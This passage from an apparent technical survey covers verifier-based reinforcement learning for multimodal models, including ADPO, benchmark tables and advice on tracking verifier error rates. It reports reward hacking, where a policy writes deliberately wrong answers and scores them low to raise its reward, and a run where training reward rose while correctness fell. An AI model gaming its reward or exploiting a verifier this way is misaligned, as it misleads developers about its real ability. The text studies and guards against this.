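Adding the two rewards together caused reward hacking, because the policy learned to write obviously wrong answers and give them low scores. Suppose the policy has a probability $p$ of solving a question and cannot tell whether it has succeeded. An honest attempt earns a total reward of about $p+0.5$. A deliberately wrong answer with a very low score earns close to 1 if the group also contains right answers, which is more than an honest attempt earns whenever $p$ is below one half.

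Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization (ADPO) prevents a good score from making up for a bad answer by computing two separate advantages. The correctness advantage applies only to the tokens of the trace and the answer, and the ranking advantage applies only to the tokens of the score.

Qiu and colleagues compared ADPO with GRPO on Qwen2-VL-7B. The GRPO policy chose among several answers by majority vote, while the ADPO policy used its own scores.

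| Answers per question | MathVista, GRPO (%) | MathVista, ADPO (%) | MMMU, GRPO (%) | MMMU, ADPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2 | 62.4 | 48.7 | 47.7 |
| 4 | 63.4 | 64.8 | 49.4 | 50.8 |
| 8 | 62.9 | 65.0 | 51.1 | 52.1 |
| 12 | 63.4 | 65.3 | 51.7 | 52.3 |

Self-verification somewhat improved the choice among several answers but did not improve single answers. With eight answers, it took 2.6 seconds per sample, a modest increase over the 2.1 seconds for a majority vote. A separate pass with the GRPO policy as judge took 5.6 seconds.

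The scores seem to reflect information specific to the model's own answers more than a general ability to check mathematics. When the ADPO model judged sets of eight MathVista answers from the GRPO policy, accuracy was 60.5%, about the same as when the untrained base model judged them (60.7%). When the answers came from the ADPO model itself, accuracy was 65.0% with the ADPO model as judge and 62.3% with the base model. The ability transferred better on phone-control tasks, where the ADPO model also improved the selection of other models' actions.

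ADPO does not need a second model, but it still depends on correct reference answers, because both of its rewards use them during training. If a reference answer is wrong, the policy learns the wrong answer and learns to be confident in it. The design does limit the effect of mistaken self-scores, since it never uses them to reward the reasoning. At test time, however, one misreading of an image can lead the policy both to answer wrongly and to give that answer a high score, with no second model to check it.

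Methods that use the model's own judgement as the reward tie the reward much more closely to the model being trained. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) argues that this coupling pushes errors in a particular direction, unlike symmetric random noise. Gupta and Joshi report a run in which the model's majority answer served as the label. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the training reward kept rising. In that run, self-verification hid the reward's dependence on the model, because nothing in the training record could reveal the error.

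### What to measure

A policy can raise its training reward by exploiting the verifier, so Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a trusted reward alongside the training reward. They also recommend measuring both of the verifier's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

Checking only accepted responses is not enough, because false negatives are among the rejected ones. A developer can take a random sample of each, have people or a trusted program label them, and scale the results up. The following made-up run produces 1,000 rollouts at each point:

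| Quantity | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that the verifier accepts | 500 | 800 |
| Accepted but wrong | 30 | 240 |
| Rejected but right | 50 | 10 |
| False-positive rate | 6% | 56% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 2% |
| Training reward | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| True accuracy | 52% | 57% |

The training reward rises by 30 points, but true accuracy rises by only five. Anyone who audited the verifier only at the start of training would have judged it good, and anyone who checked only for false negatives would have concluded that it had improved.

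Measurements between these two points help show when the failure began. Egashira and colleagues used the 256 rollouts from each training step to estimate the rewards and both error rates. They needed no extra samples because they trained for a single pass through the data, so no question had appeared in training before. This takes little extra work when a program can compute every correct answer. For image questions, a developer could do the same on a subset with reliable reference answers.

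Held-out accuracy is also necessary, because even a perfect answer key for the training questions would not have revealed the losses that DPO caused on MMMU. Testing with one attempt per question may not be enough. Zhu and Kang's policy trained entirely on wrong labels beat the untrained model on single attempts, but scored up to 6.1% lower when each had several. They also trained a policy that was rewarded only for putting the answer in the right format. It did at least as well as the policy trained on wrong labels, which showed that the latter had learned no useful mathematics from those labels. Any study of a small verifier could include this comparison, which takes little compute.

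Gupta and Joshi also recommend reporting the final checkpoint as well as the best one, repeating runs, using more than one family of models, and testing verifiers on adversarial responses. For a verifier that judges reasoning, the trusted labels must cover the traces too, and the people who write the labels need to see the image or video. In VerIPO, that would mean comparing the conclusions that Qwen3-8B extracts with those a person reads in the same traces, and counting how many preference pairs the differences change.
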